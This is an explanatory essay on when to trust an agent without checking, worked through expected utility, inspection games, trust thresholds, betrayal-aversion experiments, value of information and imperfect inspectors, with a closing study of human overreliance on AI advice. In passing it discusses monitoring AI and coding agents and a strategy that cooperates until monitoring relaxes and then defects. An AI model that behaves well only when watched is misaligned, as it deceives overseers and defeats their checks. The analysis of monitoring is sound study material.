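# Expected utility and the decision to trust an agent without checking

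## The decision to trust or to check

Anyone who hands a plan to somebody else has to decide whether to check that they follow it. Managers make this decision about new staff, tax offices about returns, and the owner of a delivery robot about the route it drives. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, treats the decision as a bet. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, treats it as one side's move in a contest, because the party being checked may take the inspector's likely choice into account. The two approaches can lead to very different decisions about the same job.

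If checking took no time or effort, there would be little to decide. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) counts both against checking, since they could go to other work. An online buyer may need a long time to tell whether goods are fake, and someone auditing an AI agent may have to simulate running its source code.

A contractor wires a house to a written plan, which sets out which cable runs to which room and what size of breaker protects each circuit. Once the plasterers close the walls, nobody can see the wiring. The owner can pay an inspector to look before then, or she can save the money and hope the contractor followed the plan. She is the supervisor and the contractor is the agent.

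The owner gains 10 if the contractor follows the plan and loses 40 if he deviates and nobody notices. She gets 0 if she refuses the job or stops it. An inspection lowers her payoff by 2 whatever it finds, and for now we assume it catches every deviation and never flags sound work. The contractor's payoffs are measured relative to his ordinary pay, so he gets 0 for complying. He gains 3, in cable and hours saved, from a deviation that goes unnoticed, and loses 12 if the inspector catches him.

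| | Contractor complies | Contractor deviates |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner checks** | owner 8, contractor 0 | owner −2, contractor −12 |
| **Owner does not check** | owner 10, contractor 0 | owner −40, contractor 3 |

If the inspector finds the fault and the owner stops the job, her payoff is −2, which is the 0 she gets for stopping minus the inspector's fee.

### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average. List the possible outcomes, score how much the chooser prefers each one, and weight each score by the probability of that outcome given the act:

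EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is an act, o is a possible outcome, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the chooser performs A, and U(o) is its utility. The rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the owner thinks the contractor has a 0.9 chance of complying and hires him without checking. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 9 − 4 = 5. Not hiring him gives her 0, so hiring him unchecked is better as long as her estimate is above 0.8.

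The sizes of utilities, which are not sums of money, matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, the probability of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for carrying an umbrella in any weather, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for walking dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the same outcomes are scored 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Sizes matter in the house example too. If an unnoticed deviation meant a loss of 100 for the owner instead of 40, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but at a 0.9 chance of compliance the unchecked hire would be worth −1, and she should refuse it.

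Multiplying all of the owner's figures by ten, or adding seven to each, would change none of her decisions. Her 10 and the contractor's 3 are therefore on separate scales, so we can't conclude from the table that a deviation hurts her thirteen times as much as it helps him. The analysis doesn't need that comparison, because it depends only on what each of them would do given their own numbers.

### Best responses and equilibrium

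The owner supplied the 0.9 herself, but the contractor has payoffs too and can think about what she will do. This makes the situation a game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as one where at least one party can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. Whether thinner cable benefits the contractor depends on whether an inspector is coming, and whether the inspector is worth 2 to the owner depends on which cable the contractor uses.

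A best response is the choice that gives one player the highest expected payoff against a given choice by the other. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, said that such a strategy "counters" the others. If the owner never checks, the contractor's best response is to deviate, which gives him 3 rather than 0. If she always checks, his best response is to comply, which gives him 0 rather than −12.

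A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. No cell of the table meets this condition. If the owner checks and the contractor complies, the owner would rather stop checking and save the fee. Once she stops, the contractor would rather deviate. Once he deviates, she would rather check, and then he would rather comply, which returns them to where they started.

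A mixed strategy is a random choice among options with set probabilities. For example, an owner with many houses might inspect one job in five, picked at random. The contractor then expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0 from deviating, the same as from complying, so he has no reason to prefer either. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The house game therefore has an equilibrium, even though no cell of its table is stable.

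*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, which has the same circular incentives. If every passenger paid, the inspectors' wages would be wasted, but without inspectors, passengers who care only about money would stop paying. In equilibrium, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, so the expected fine equals the fare and passengers save nothing on average by not paying. If the fine is twenty times the fare, the operator checks one passenger in twenty.

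Munich's actual figures roughly fitted that rate. The model also predicts that the fines will just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that the inspections were not purely random, because habitual dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors and got away before the check. For a mixed strategy to work, checks must happen at the right frequency and the other side must be unable to tell when one is coming.

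Theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* presents two interpretations. In the first, the owner decides by drawing lots. In the second, the probabilities describe the contractor's uncertainty about her decision, which she may have reached without drawing lots. The second is more natural for an owner with one house, because she will either call the inspector or not, and the contractor responds to how likely he thinks she is to call.

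### Checks before, during and after the work

People use "check" for acts at quite different moments, and the moment determines what the act can do.

The owner can read the plan beforehand. An electrician friend might notice that it puts the oven on a lighting cable, and correcting a drawing costs almost nothing. Reading the plan can prevent losses caused by errors in it. But it gives no evidence that the contractor will follow the plan, so it can't prevent the loss of 40 in the example, which comes from departing from a good plan.

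She can have someone watch the work as it happens, as with the inspection before the walls close. That inspection reduces the loss from 40 to 2, but only because the job can still be stopped when the inspector finds the fault.

Or she can audit afterwards, say by opening a wall a year later. If she finds bad cable, she has already lived with it for a year, but she can penalize the contractor and avoid hiring him again. The audit doesn't repair the wiring, and whether it prevents bad work depends on how likely he thought an audit was when he did the job. With the penalty still at 12, he would have complied from the start if he had been certain that somebody would open that wall.

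Avenhaus models this trade-off for a nuclear or chemical facility under an international treaty. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to detect any violation. Lighter inspections during the year may miss a violation and may raise false alarms, but they shorten the time a violation can run, and the harm grows in proportion to that time. If the penalty is larger than everything the state could gain from a year-long violation, the state complies without interim inspections, and adding them would only produce false alarms. If the gain is larger than the penalty, the year-end inspection alone no longer deters a violation, and interim inspections become useful.

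*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines a violation as deterred when the inspectee's expected payoff from it is lower than from behaving legally. An audit can meet that standard as well as a live inspection can, but it won't deter a contractor who doesn't weigh expected payoffs or who doubts that anyone will ever look.

The distinction between watching and auditing is also less sharp in the treaty model. Some losses happen all at once, while others build up over time. If bad wiring could start a fire in any month of the next twenty years, opening the wall in the first month still spares the owner most of the risk. An inspection is late when the loss can no longer be undone, which may be well before or well after the contractor finishes the job.

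### Inability and choice

A contractor may depart from the plan because he misread it or never learned to join that type of cable. He may also do so because the thinner cable saves him 3. The result for the owner is −40 either way, but the prospect of a check affects the two kinds of failure differently.

If the owner checks with probability q, a contractor who is choosing whether to deviate expects 3(1 − q) − 12q = 3 − 15q from deviating. This falls from 3 if she never checks to 0 if she checks one job in five, and to −4.5 if she checks every other job. A contractor who cannot do the work isn't making this choice, so q does not affect how he performs. If he botches one job in ten, he will do so however often she checks. Checking is still useful to the owner because it finds the botched job before the plaster goes on.

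The line between inability and choice is somewhat blurred, because a contractor partly chooses how careful to be and whether to read the manual. Some mistakes that look like inability will therefore become less common once he expects an inspector. A mistake fairly counts as inability if he would have made it even with enough reason to get the work right.

Game theorists and researchers on human–robot interaction have each tended to study one side of this. *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) compares their definitions of trust. The robotics researchers inherited a definition based on ability, integrity and benevolence. Game theorists define a trust game by its payoffs: being betrayed must be worse than not trusting, having trust honoured must be better than not trusting, and the agent must be tempted to betray. The house example meets these conditions, with −40 for betrayal,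 10 for honoured trust and the contractor's 3 as the temptation. But Razin and Feigh note that a game defined this way leaves out capability. In their example of an autonomous car, the car or its maker gets 30 for driving well and −50 for failing, so there is no temptation to fail. A passenger who distrusts that car is worried about its competence, and the threat of being monitored will not improve its ability to detect a cyclist.

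A model can include both honest mistakes and deliberate cheating. Perret and colleagues give every agent a small probability of mistakenly doing the opposite of what its strategy prescribes. They also include a strategy that cooperates until its partner relaxes the monitoring and then defects for good. An observer who sees a single bad action can't tell which of the two produced it. Avenhaus considers passengers who own a monthly ticket but have left it at home, and reports that including them does not change the results significantly. That may well be right for bus fares, but with 40 at stake on every job, an agent who makes an honest mistake can cost the owner as much as one who cheats.

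### Is the chance of compliance a fact?

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on game theory describes a thought experiment in which a traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, rocks sometimes fall on another, and cobras live on the third. Someone who watches for a while might estimate the danger at 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras, and can rely on those figures because neither rocks nor cobras try to mislead an observer. The article then supposes that the traveller is a fugitive and that a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank. Any good reason for the fugitive to pick a bridge is now also a reason for the pursuer to wait there, so more observation of the rocks can't settle which bridge to take.

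The contractor could be like the rocks. In that case the owner can ask for references, look at past jobs, arrive at her 0.9 and put it into the formula. The simple expected utility calculation suits that case. It distinguishes acts, which the chooser controls, from states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as things outside her control. The calculation with 0.9 treats the contractor's compliance as a state whose probability is the same whichever act she picks.

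He could also be like the pursuer. Suppose the owner telephones his last ten customers and nine report sound wiring, but all ten had hired an inspector. Those jobs show how he works when he expects an inspection, and she would be using them to justify skipping one. If he cares only about the payoffs in the table and is sure that nobody will inspect, he deviates. The probability of sound wiring is then 0 instead of 0.9, and the unchecked hire that seemed to be worth 5 is worth −40. Keeping her decision secret does not help, because he acts on what he expects her to do.

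Most real contractors are presumably a mix of the two. But before the owner can trust any calculation, she has to work out whether the chance of compliance is a fact about the contractor that she can estimate or depends on her own checking.

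## Trust as a bet on the chance of compliance

Suppose no inspector is available, so the owner can only hire the contractor and rely on him or turn him away. The sociologist James Coleman treated this kind of choice as a bet in *Foundations of social theory* (1990). He had already given the rule in the paper *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), where he wrote that someone deciding whether to trust weighs how much she could lose, how much she could win, and her chance of winning, as a gambler does.

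One of Coleman's examples is a telephone call to Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his repaired ship without payment and a weekend in port would cost him at least £20,000. The manager arranged the payment in minutes, with nothing signed. He knew exactly what the bank could lose and had a less exact idea of what it could gain in future business from the shipowner. He described the decision as an equation with one unknown, whether it would work out. Coleman observes that the chance of compliance is often less well known than the possible loss or gain, so people look for information that moves their estimate of it well away from the point where they could decide either way.

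### The threshold

Let p be the owner's probability that the contractor complies, G her gain if he does and L her loss if he doesn't. Relying on him is worth more than turning him away if

pG > (1 − p)L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's form, p/(1 − p) > L/G. The left side is the odds of compliance and the right side is the loss as a multiple of the gain. Collecting the terms in p instead gives the threshold:

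p > L/(G + L)

For the owner this is 40/50, or 0.8, as found earlier. She needs odds of compliance better than four to one, and her estimate of 0.9 gives odds of nine to one.

G and L are measured from what the owner would have if she turned the contractor away, which so far has been 0. Suppose her brother-in-law, a retired electrician, is certain to do a plainer job worth 4 to her. Compared with that, hiring the contractor gains her 6 if he complies and loses her 44 if he doesn't, so the threshold rises to 44/50 = 0.88. If the plainer job were worth 6, the threshold would be 0.92 and she should turn the contractor away, even though he is as reliable as before. In general, she should rely on the agent when p > (S − B)/(G − B), where S is the payoff from the safe option, B is the payoff if the agent deviates, and G is the payoff if he complies.

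James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, criticizes Coleman's model for assuming that a person who declines to trust walks away, when in practice she could buy insurance, go to court or monitor the agent. Any of these can be better for her than walking away, which raises the chance of compliance she needs before relying on the agent without such protection.

### More to lose than to gain

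In 1958, the psychologist Morton Deutsch defined a person as trusting that something will happen if he expects it and acts on that expectation, knowing that he will suffer more if he is wrong than he will benefit if he is right. Deutsch later added that the person makes himself vulnerable to somebody whose behaviour he doesn't control.

In Coleman's notation, Deutsch requires L to be larger than G, which puts the threshold above one half. The house example meets this requirement. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call the restriction arbitrary and point out that Coleman had also objected to it, because it excludes many ordinary cases of trust. Suppose the owner's loss from bad wiring were 8 instead of 40. The threshold would fall to 8/18, or about 0.44, but she would still depend on the contractor and still be worse off if he cheated her.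 It would be odd to say that she trusts him when the loss is 11 but not when it is 9.

Castelfranchi and Falcone keep Deutsch's idea of vulnerability and agree with him that greater risk calls for more trust. They argue that the trust required increases smoothly with the risk, and that only the decision to rely on someone is all or nothing. The formula supports them, since it has no jump or kink where L equals G.

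### Regret and guilt

Coleman's gains and losses can be read as money, but people also care about how they came to win or lose it. Snijders and Keren, in *Determinants of trust* (1999), used utilities instead. As James presents their condition, a person trusts when

p > (U(y) − U(z)) / (U(x) − U(z))

Here x is what she gets if the agent honours her trust, y what she gets if she doesn't trust him, and z what she gets if he abuses her trust. This is the same formula as for the safe option, but each term can also include feelings.

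If the owner would blame herself for having hired a cheat, her regret makes the worst outcome worse. Regret equivalent to a further loss of 10 would raise her threshold from 0.8 to 50/60, or about 0.83. If the contractor's guilt over cheating her would outweigh the 3 he gains from it, he has no reason to cheat, and an owner who knows this can raise her estimate of p.

People respond to these quantities. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, report that when Snijders and Keren varied the payoffs, both the ratio on the right-hand side and the size of the agent's temptation strongly affected whether people trusted. Bolle and Kaehler (2006), in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*, tested whether trust becomes more common as its average profitability rises. They could not confirm this by pooling earlier experiments, but they found support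 in their own experiment, which used a wider range of payoffs. That people trust more when trusting pays better is a fairly weak finding, because it doesn't show whether they switch at the threshold the formula gives.

### Betrayal aversion

Bohnet and Zeckhauser measured the switching point directly to test whether people treat a stranger's choice like a lottery with the same odds and prizes. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, each decision maker could take a guaranteed $10 or accept a gamble that paid $15 or $8. Someone who cares only about her average winnings should accept the gamble if the chance of getting $15 is above (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29.

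In the trust game, the decision maker could play safe, which paid her and an anonymous partner $10 each, or trust the partner. A trusted partner could give them $15 each, or take $22 and leave her $8. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's risky dictator game had the same payoffs, but a marble drawn from a bowl replaced the partner's choice. In a third condition, the decision maker faced the lottery with no partner. Comparing the third condition with the risky dictator game shows whether people mind what the other person earns, and comparing the risky dictator game with the trust game shows whether they mind that the other person decides.

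Before revealing the odds, the experimenters asked each decision maker for her minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of the $15 at which she would give up the certain $10. In the trust game, the actual chance was the share of partners in that session who had chosen the even split, which was 9 out of 31 over the two sessions. The experimenters filled the bowl to match, with 29 white marbles in 100. If a decision maker's minimum was no higher than the actual chance, her gamble went ahead; otherwise she got the $10. She had no reason to misstate her minimum, because overstating it could exclude her from a gamble she wanted and understating it could commit her to one she didn't want.

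| Condition | What settles the gamble | Decision makers | Mean minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery alone | Marble | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Risky dictator game | Marble | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | Partner | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The 0.22 gap between the trust game and the matching gamble was statistically significant, unlike the gap between the two marble conditions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser infer that betrayal hurts people beyond the money they lose, so they demand better odds when trusting a person than when betting on a marble draw.

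*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) adds the harm of betrayal to the formula. The good outcome has a value of 1, the bad outcome 0 and the safe one s, and betrayal lowers the bad outcome to −b. The minimum acceptable probability is then s in the matching gamble and (s + b)/(1 + b) in the trust game. With the 2004 averages of 0.32 and 0.54, b is about 0.48, as though betrayal itself hurt about half as much as getting the bad outcome instead of the good one. An owner who felt the same way about her contractor would need a probability of about 0.86 instead of 0.8. She would still hire him at 0.9, but by a much smaller margin.

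The same paper repeated the experiment with 688 new participants in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. The average gap was 0.15 when their data were pooled with the original American data. The gap was positive in all six countries, ranging from 0.08 in Brazil to 0.25 in Oman, but it was not statistically significant in Brazil or China.

In their 2004 paper, Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider other explanations for the gap. People may dislike giving up control, the effort of judging a stranger, or owing their winnings to somebody's kindness. They concede that their data can't separate these from a dislike of being betrayed. They favour betrayal as the explanation because in other experiments employers paid to punish workers who had taken a good wage and then shirked, which looks more like anger at being cheated than dislike of losing control.

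A more serious criticism concerns the measure itself. Bohnet and Zeckhauser assumed that a decision maker's guess about the actual chance would not affect her stated minimum, because the minimum is a cutoff that applies whatever the chance turns out to be. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, reply that this holds for someone who maximises expected utility, but that most people depart from expected utility when they don't know the odds. In one example they work out, a person with no betrayal aversion who dislikes unknown odds and has different hunches about partners and marbles would state a minimum of 0.73 in the trust game and 0.39 in the matching gamble. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* provides some direct evidence against the assumption, since people in that experiment stated lower minimums when they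 faced worse prospects.

Li and colleagues then ran an experiment that did not rely on stated minimums. They measured the known chance of winning that each participant considered as good as a bet on a card from an unknown deck, a partner's choice of snack, or a partner's choice in a trust game. Participants disliked betting on the card but showed no such aversion to betting on the partner, even when the partner could betray them. However, they adjusted their bets less to differences in likelihood when betrayal was possible. This made betting on a partner relatively attractive when a good outcome was unlikely and relatively unattractive when it was likely.

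Other studies have also failed to find betrayal aversion. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2012) found none when participants knew the odds, having been told that their chance of meeting a trustworthy partner was 46% or 80%. *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions* (Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues, 2019) varied the payoffs in trust games and lotteries with 839 participants and again found that betrayal aversion did not guide decisions. The gap in stated minimums has appeared in several countries, so it is probably real, but it is much less certain that dread of betrayal causes it. Adding a fixed amount for betrayal to every estimate of L would therefore be a mistake.

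### Trusting strangers too often

*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reviews experiments in which people trust far more often than Coleman's rule recommends. Betrayal aversion alone would make them trust less often than the rule recommends. A participant can keep $5 or give it to an anonymous stranger, who receives $20. The stranger then returns $10 or keeps everything. The two never meet, so the participant can't be building a reputation or a relationship.

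In two studies, participants who could hand $5 to a stranger put the chance that the stranger would return the money at 45% and 59% on average. They said they would need an average chance of 62% and 75% to stake the same $5 on a lottery paying $10. Judged by each person's two answers, only 30% should have handed over the money, but 64% did so in one study and 56% in the other.

They were also wrong about the strangers, 79% and 90% of whom returned the money. One explanation for this pessimism, described in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, is that people find out when they have trusted someone unreliable but rarely when they have distrusted someone reliable. For example, a homeowner who turns a contractor away never learns how he would have wired her house.

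Dunning and colleagues think that people hand over money they half expect to lose because they feel obliged to, since refusing would imply that the stranger is dishonest. In one experiment, the partner had to flip a coin instead of deciding, so keeping the $5 implied nothing about anyone's character. The rate of trust fell from 67% to 44%, although the coin gave slightly better odds than the partner did. Participants also said that refusing was less rude when a coin decided the outcome.

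The best predictor of trust was how much more tense and guilty participants expected to feel about refusing than about trusting. It accounted for 13% of the variation in their choices, compared with 9% for their expectation of being repaid and 0.3% for their tolerance of risk. How betrayed they expected to feel did not predict their choice. Making the decision completely private did not reduce trust, so participants weren't trusting to look good. They were also no more willing to gamble on a coin flip when a win would also pay another person, which counts against generosity as an explanation.

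These results conflict less with the 2004 experiment than they appear to. Writing down a minimum probability sets a policy for a pool of strangers and insults nobody, whereas keeping the $5 means turning down a particular person. That difference may explain some of the disagreement, though the experiments also used different payoffs. The stakes were also small. When asked why they had handed over the money, participants most often answered that it was only $5, although some of them had refused to risk the same amount on a lottery. An owner might feel awkward about doubting her contractor to his face, but with 40 to lose she has a much better reason to do it anyway.

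Snijders and Keren's formula can also explain this finding. In the $5 game the threshold is one half. If refusing feels as bad as losing a dollar, the safe option is worth $4 and the threshold drops to 0.4, so a participant who expects repayment 45% of the time is right to trust. But the formula can explain too little trust by how bad betrayal feels and too much by how bad it feels to be rude, so it will fit any result unless those feelings are measured separately. These findings make Coleman's rule a poor guide to how people decide, though they don't make it bad advice.

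### Where p comes from

The rule requires a value of p but doesn't specify how to estimate it. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that Coleman stresses the importance of information but cannot explain which information matters. A father who wants to know whether a young man will treat his daughter well asks about the man's character and upbringing and ignores the colour of his car. To explain why, we need a theory of what makes the young man behave well or badly, and p only summarises the conclusion we reach from that theory.

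The experiments show how much p can vary. In Boston, 29% of partners chose the even split, while in the two $5 studies 79% and 90% returned the money. All these partners were strangers in a laboratory who could earn more by betraying someone. The decision maker could not have worked out from her own gains and losses which group she was dealing with.

Sato (1999) argues in *Trust and Communication* that Coleman doesn't explain why the person trusting can't be sure what the agent will do. If the agent has payoffs and chooses between them, she should be able to work out his choice. Sato instead models trust as a game in which the agent is either honest or greedy and the person trusting doesn't know which. The equilibria of this game reproduce Coleman's result. In the house example, an honest contractor follows the plan unwatched and a greedy one takes the 3. If nine contractors in ten are honest,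 the owner's p is 0.9 and she hires. Her uncertainty is now about which type the contractor is, and each type has a reason for what he does.

Once the agent acts for reasons, p, the chance that he complies, can change without any change in his character. In Sato's second game, many people deal with the same agent and tell each other how he treated them. In one equilibrium, even a greedy agent behaves well. In that equilibrium, the chance that a greedy contractor does sound wiring rises from 0 to 1 because his customers talk to each other.

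## What a single check is worth

Suppose the owner has settled on a value of p that nothing she does about this job will change. The inspector is available again, so besides hiring the contractor on trust or turning him away, she can pay c to find out whether the wiring follows the plan and let the job go ahead only if it does.

### Trust, check or refuse

If the contractor complies, a check leaves her with G − c. If he deviates, she stops the job and loses only the fee. Her three expected utilities are:

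- Trust: pG − (1 − p)L
- Check: pG − c
- Refuse: 0

Checking beats trusting when c < (1 − p)L, that is, when the fee is smaller than the loss she would expect from hiring him unchecked. It beats refusing when c < pG, when the fee is smaller than the gain she would expect to give up by turning him away. Solving both conditions for p, she should check when

c/G < p < 1 − c/L

With a gain of 10, a loss of 40 and a fee of 2, this range runs from 0.2 to 0.95.

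| p | Trust | Check | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35 | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | −15 | 3 | 0 | Check |
| 0.80 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Check |
| 0.90 | 5 | 7 | 0 | Check |
| 0.97 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0 | Trust |

At 0.9 she was right to hire the contractor when the only alternative was to turn him away, but if an inspector is available, she gives up 2 by hiring without an inspection. The inspector makes a bigger difference for contractors between 0.2 and 0.8, because she can hire any whose work passes instead of refusing them all. That band is four times as wide as the one from 0.8 to 0.95, where she would hire without an inspector but does better to use one.

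A larger possible loss raises only the upper boundary. If bad wiring cost her 400 instead of 40, she would need p above 0.995 to skip the inspection, but she would still start checking at p = 0.2, because a perfect inspection removes the loss whatever its size. A safe alternative changes both G and L. Suppose her brother-in-law will still do his plainer job, worth 4, after a failed inspection. Then G becomes 6, L becomes 44, and she should check when p is between about 0.33 and 0.95.

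As the fee rises, the two boundaries move towards each other. They meet when c/G = 1 − c/L, which gives

c = GL/(G + L)

In the example, a check is worth at most 400/50, or 8. If the inspector charges more than that, then at every value of p either trusting or refusing is better than checking.

The boundaries meet at p = 0.8, where she is undecided between trusting and refusing. Before the fee, an inspection is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L, which both equal 8 at this threshold. Below it, she would have refused without an inspection, so inspecting helps by finding good work she would have missed, which is more likely as p grows. Above it, she would have hired him anyway, so inspecting helps only by catching bad work, which becomes less likely as p grows.

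An inspection can be worth little even when a contractor is likely to be unreliable. An owner who gives a contractor one chance in ten of being reliable would turn him away without an inspection. Inspecting him is worth only 1 to her because it would probably confirm that decision.

### When a result would change the decision

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information: the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus the expected utility of deciding without it. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published in 1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer developed techniques for applying utility and subjective probability to practical sampling problems, where the question is whether more data is worth collecting. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* applied the idea to a construction company bidding for a contract.

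Information has value only if at least one possible result would change the decision. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307* lecture notes give the example of hiring an expert, whose report is worth zero if the client would make the same decision whatever the expert reports. The notes add that no imperfect source can be worth more than perfect information. An owner at p = 0.9 should therefore never pay more than 4 for an inspection of any quality.

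The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and traces another early version to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. As Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof, it compares two quantities:

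max over acts of Σ P(k) × EU(act given k) ≤ Σ P(k) × [max over acts of EU(act given k)]

Here k is a possible result of the inspection. On the left, the chooser picks one act without seeing the result. On the right, she picks the best act for each result. At p = 0.9 the left side is 5, from hiring without checking. The right side is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because she goes ahead after a pass and stops after a fail. The difference, 4, is what the inspection is worth before subtracting the fee.

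Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, since it could choose the same regime everywhere.

The proof assumes that looking uses no money, time or other resources, causes no missed opportunities, and doesn't affect anything that the success of the acts depends on. It also assumes that the chooser updates by conditionalization, which means that her new probability for a claim equals her old probability for it given what she has learned, and that she then picks the act with the highest expected utility.

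Free information can do harm when these conditions fail, and perhaps in other cases too. Schwarz describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only if she doesn't know who the villain is. A free plot summary would spoil the novel by telling her.

In Ahmed and Salow's example, the single hand of an unmarked clock can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position only to three neighbouring numbers. The observer can bet 60 cents that the number is odd, or 60 cents that it is even, and a winning bet pays $1. Without looking, she should make neither bet. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves her with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She knows in advance that a glance will lead her to the losing bet wherever the hand is, so she should decline the free look.

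The clock example relies on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. An observer who knew that her glance had left 52, 53 and 54 as the possible positions could work out that the hand was at 53. An inspector's written pass or fail doesn't create this problem. Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with "make your act depend on the answer to a question", which an owner does by hiring after a pass and stopping after a fail.

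The assumption that checking changes nothing else matters more for the contractor. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that gathering information in a contest can change what competitors do, so the states may no longer be independent of the chooser's acts. The range from 0.2 to 0.95 applies to a contractor who would do the same work whether or not he expected an inspector.

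### Missed faults and false alarms

Real inspectors miss faults and sometimes condemn sound work. Let d be the probability that a check detects a real deviation and f the probability that it wrongly flags compliance. If the owner stops every job the inspector flags, she avoids a loss of L whenever he catches a deviation and gives up a gain of G whenever he raises a false alarm. Checking therefore beats trusting when

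(1 − p)dL − pfG > c

An inspector who catches nine faults in ten and wrongly flags one sound job in twenty has d = 0.9 and f = 0.05. At p = 0.9 his inspection is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 3.6 − 0.45 = 3.15. This exceeds the fee of 2, so the owner should still use him. Her expected utility is 6.15, compared with 7 for a perfect inspection and 5 for trusting.

Checking beats refusing when p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L > c. The loss L now appears because a missed fault costs the full 40. Checking is now best only when p is between about 0.44 and 0.93. The lower boundary has more than doubled, while the upper one has barely moved. An inspector who misses one fault in ten is therefore good enough for contractors the owner nearly trusts, but not for those she has good reason to doubt. At p = 0.3, for example, a perfect inspection would have been worth buying, but this one would leave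 her almost 2 worse off than refusing the job.

Suppose a friend offers to look at the wiring for free. He would notice a real fault 30% of the time and would object to sound work 20% of the time. If he objects, the chance that the contractor complied falls from 0.9 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.03), or about 0.86. That is still above 0.8, so the owner should go ahead. She should also go ahead if he finds nothing wrong. His opinion is worth nothing to her because it can't change her decision.

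In general, when the owner would otherwise trust the contractor, a flag can change her mind only if

d/f > [p/(1 − p)] × (G/L)

At p = 0.9 the right side is 2.25. The inspector's ratio of 18 exceeds this, so the inspection is useful, but the friend's ratio is only 1.5, so his opinion is not. At p = 0.8 the right side would fall to 1 and the friend's opinion would be of some use, though it would be worth only 0.8.

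Even the good inspector becomes useless when deviations are rare enough. A third of his flags are false alarms at p = 0.9, and about 85% are at p = 0.99. In the second case, an owner who sees a flag should conclude the wiring is probably sound and let the job continue.

Anyone who monitors many actions faces the same problem on a larger scale. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones when real problems are rare. Someone has to review every alarm, and the house example leaves out that work. There, the owner loses the whole gain of 10 after a false alarm because she stops the job at once. A second opinion could reduce that loss, but she would have to pay for another check.

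### Do people check when it pays?

The model predicts that people will check more when checking takes less effort and when an unnoticed error does more harm. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested both predictions in five experiments with 731 online participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Earlier studies had generally found that people accepted wrong AI advice just as often when the AI gave explanations, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected instead that checking the explanations had taken about as much work as doing the task.

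Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored on their own in pilot studies. The experimenters measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

To make checking easier, the experimenters drew the AI's route on the maze for some participants, who could then look for a place where it crossed a wall. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the drawn route reduced overreliance. It made no difference in small mazes, which were easy to solve, and no clear difference in medium ones, where they had expected it to help. Participants who got the route as a list of written directions, which is tedious to follow, accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw it drawn. In a version where the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 participants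 accepted no wrong suggestions.

In the fourth experiment, 114 participants earned a bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved, and they relied less on wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. In the last experiment, people gave up more of their pay to get a drawn route than a written one.

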